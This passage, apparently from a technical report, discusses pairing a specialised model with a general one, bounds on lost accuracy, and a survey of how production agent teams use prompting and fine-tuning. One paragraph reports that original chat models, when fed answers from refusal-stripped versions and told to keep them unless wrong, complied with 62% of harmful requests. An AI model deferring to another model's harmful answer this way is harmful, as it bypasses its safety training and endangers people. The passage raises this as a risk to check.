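The specialised model does each task the same way as the original but uses different weights $w$. Suppose that, for a question outside its field, each weight is lower than the original by at most a share $\rho$. The specialised model then gives every reply a probability of at least $(1-\rho)P_0(y\mid x)$, where $P_0$ is the original model's probability. If error is measured as the KL divergence from the best possible replies, it rises by at most $-\ln(1-\rho)$, or about 0.11 for $\rho=0.1$.

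The limit is useful only if the original model ignores irrelevant answers. The researchers measured attention in one model, meaning how much weight it gives each part of its prompt. The specialist's answer received 37% of the attention when the question was about food and 15% when it was not. This fits the theory, although attention is only indirect evidence of what influenced a reply.

The assumption fails when the specialist's answer is relevant but harmful. The researchers compared seven chat models with versions that other developers had altered to stop them refusing. The original models complied with 17% of harmful requests and the altered versions with 71%. When the original models were given the altered versions' answers, they complied with 62%. The instruction to keep an answer unless it was wrong largely overrode the original models' safety training.

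The utility could use this method with a small sorter fine-tuned on labelled reports. The sorter would suggest a category, and a general model would make the final choice and write to the customer. In a similar experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash estimated the nutrients in meals with an average error of 17.4, compared with 16.5 for a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. Gemini's error fell to 14.1 when its prompt included Qwen's answers.

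The general model would keep its other abilities because its weights never change. But the utility would have to run two models for every report and would still need labels to train the sorter. The utility should also check how often the general model corrects the sorter's mistakes, since the harmful-request test suggests it may accept many of them.

### What teams do in practice

Surveys of working systems show what teams choose when they have to maintain what they build. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents, systems in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 other systems in production or pilot use.

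Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams (70%) used models without fine-tuning or reinforcement learning of their own. This figure comes only from the interviews, although the paper's summary lists it alongside results from the 86 surveyed systems. Even a random sample of 20 teams would give a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%, and this sample was not random because the researchers began with their own professional contacts.

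Two teams said that existing models already met their needs. Others cited the work of training and the need to repeat it whenever the underlying model changes. Prompts can also need revising when the model changes. One team kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade could break workflows that depended on the old model's behaviour.

Five teams used supervised fine-tuning for work that depended on knowledge of a particular business. Two of them used it consistently, and the other three used it only for clients who had training data and for whom the cost was justified. Four of the five also used unmodified models in the same system. Another team, working on scientific research, used models trained with reinforcement learning.

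Teams also trained models for speed and to reduce running costs. Of the four teams with a strict limit on response time, three used models with tuned weights. Another team fine-tuned an open model to maintain computer infrastructure because a commercial model would have cost too much at its volume of work. Neither reason applies to the utility, which can wait a few minutes for a report to be sorted and could sort all 20,000 reports for a few dollars.

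People still write most prompts. In the survey, 34% of systems used prompts written entirely by hand, and 45% used prompts people drafted with help from a language model. Only 9% used software that searches for better prompts automatically.

These choices are better evidence about cost and convenience than about accuracy. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of tasks with known answers and relied on user feedback, live trials and monitoring, so most had no direct way to measure whether a fine-tuned model would have made fewer mistakes. The other five usually built their set from material they already had, such as support tickets and logs. The utility could do the same with its old repair records.
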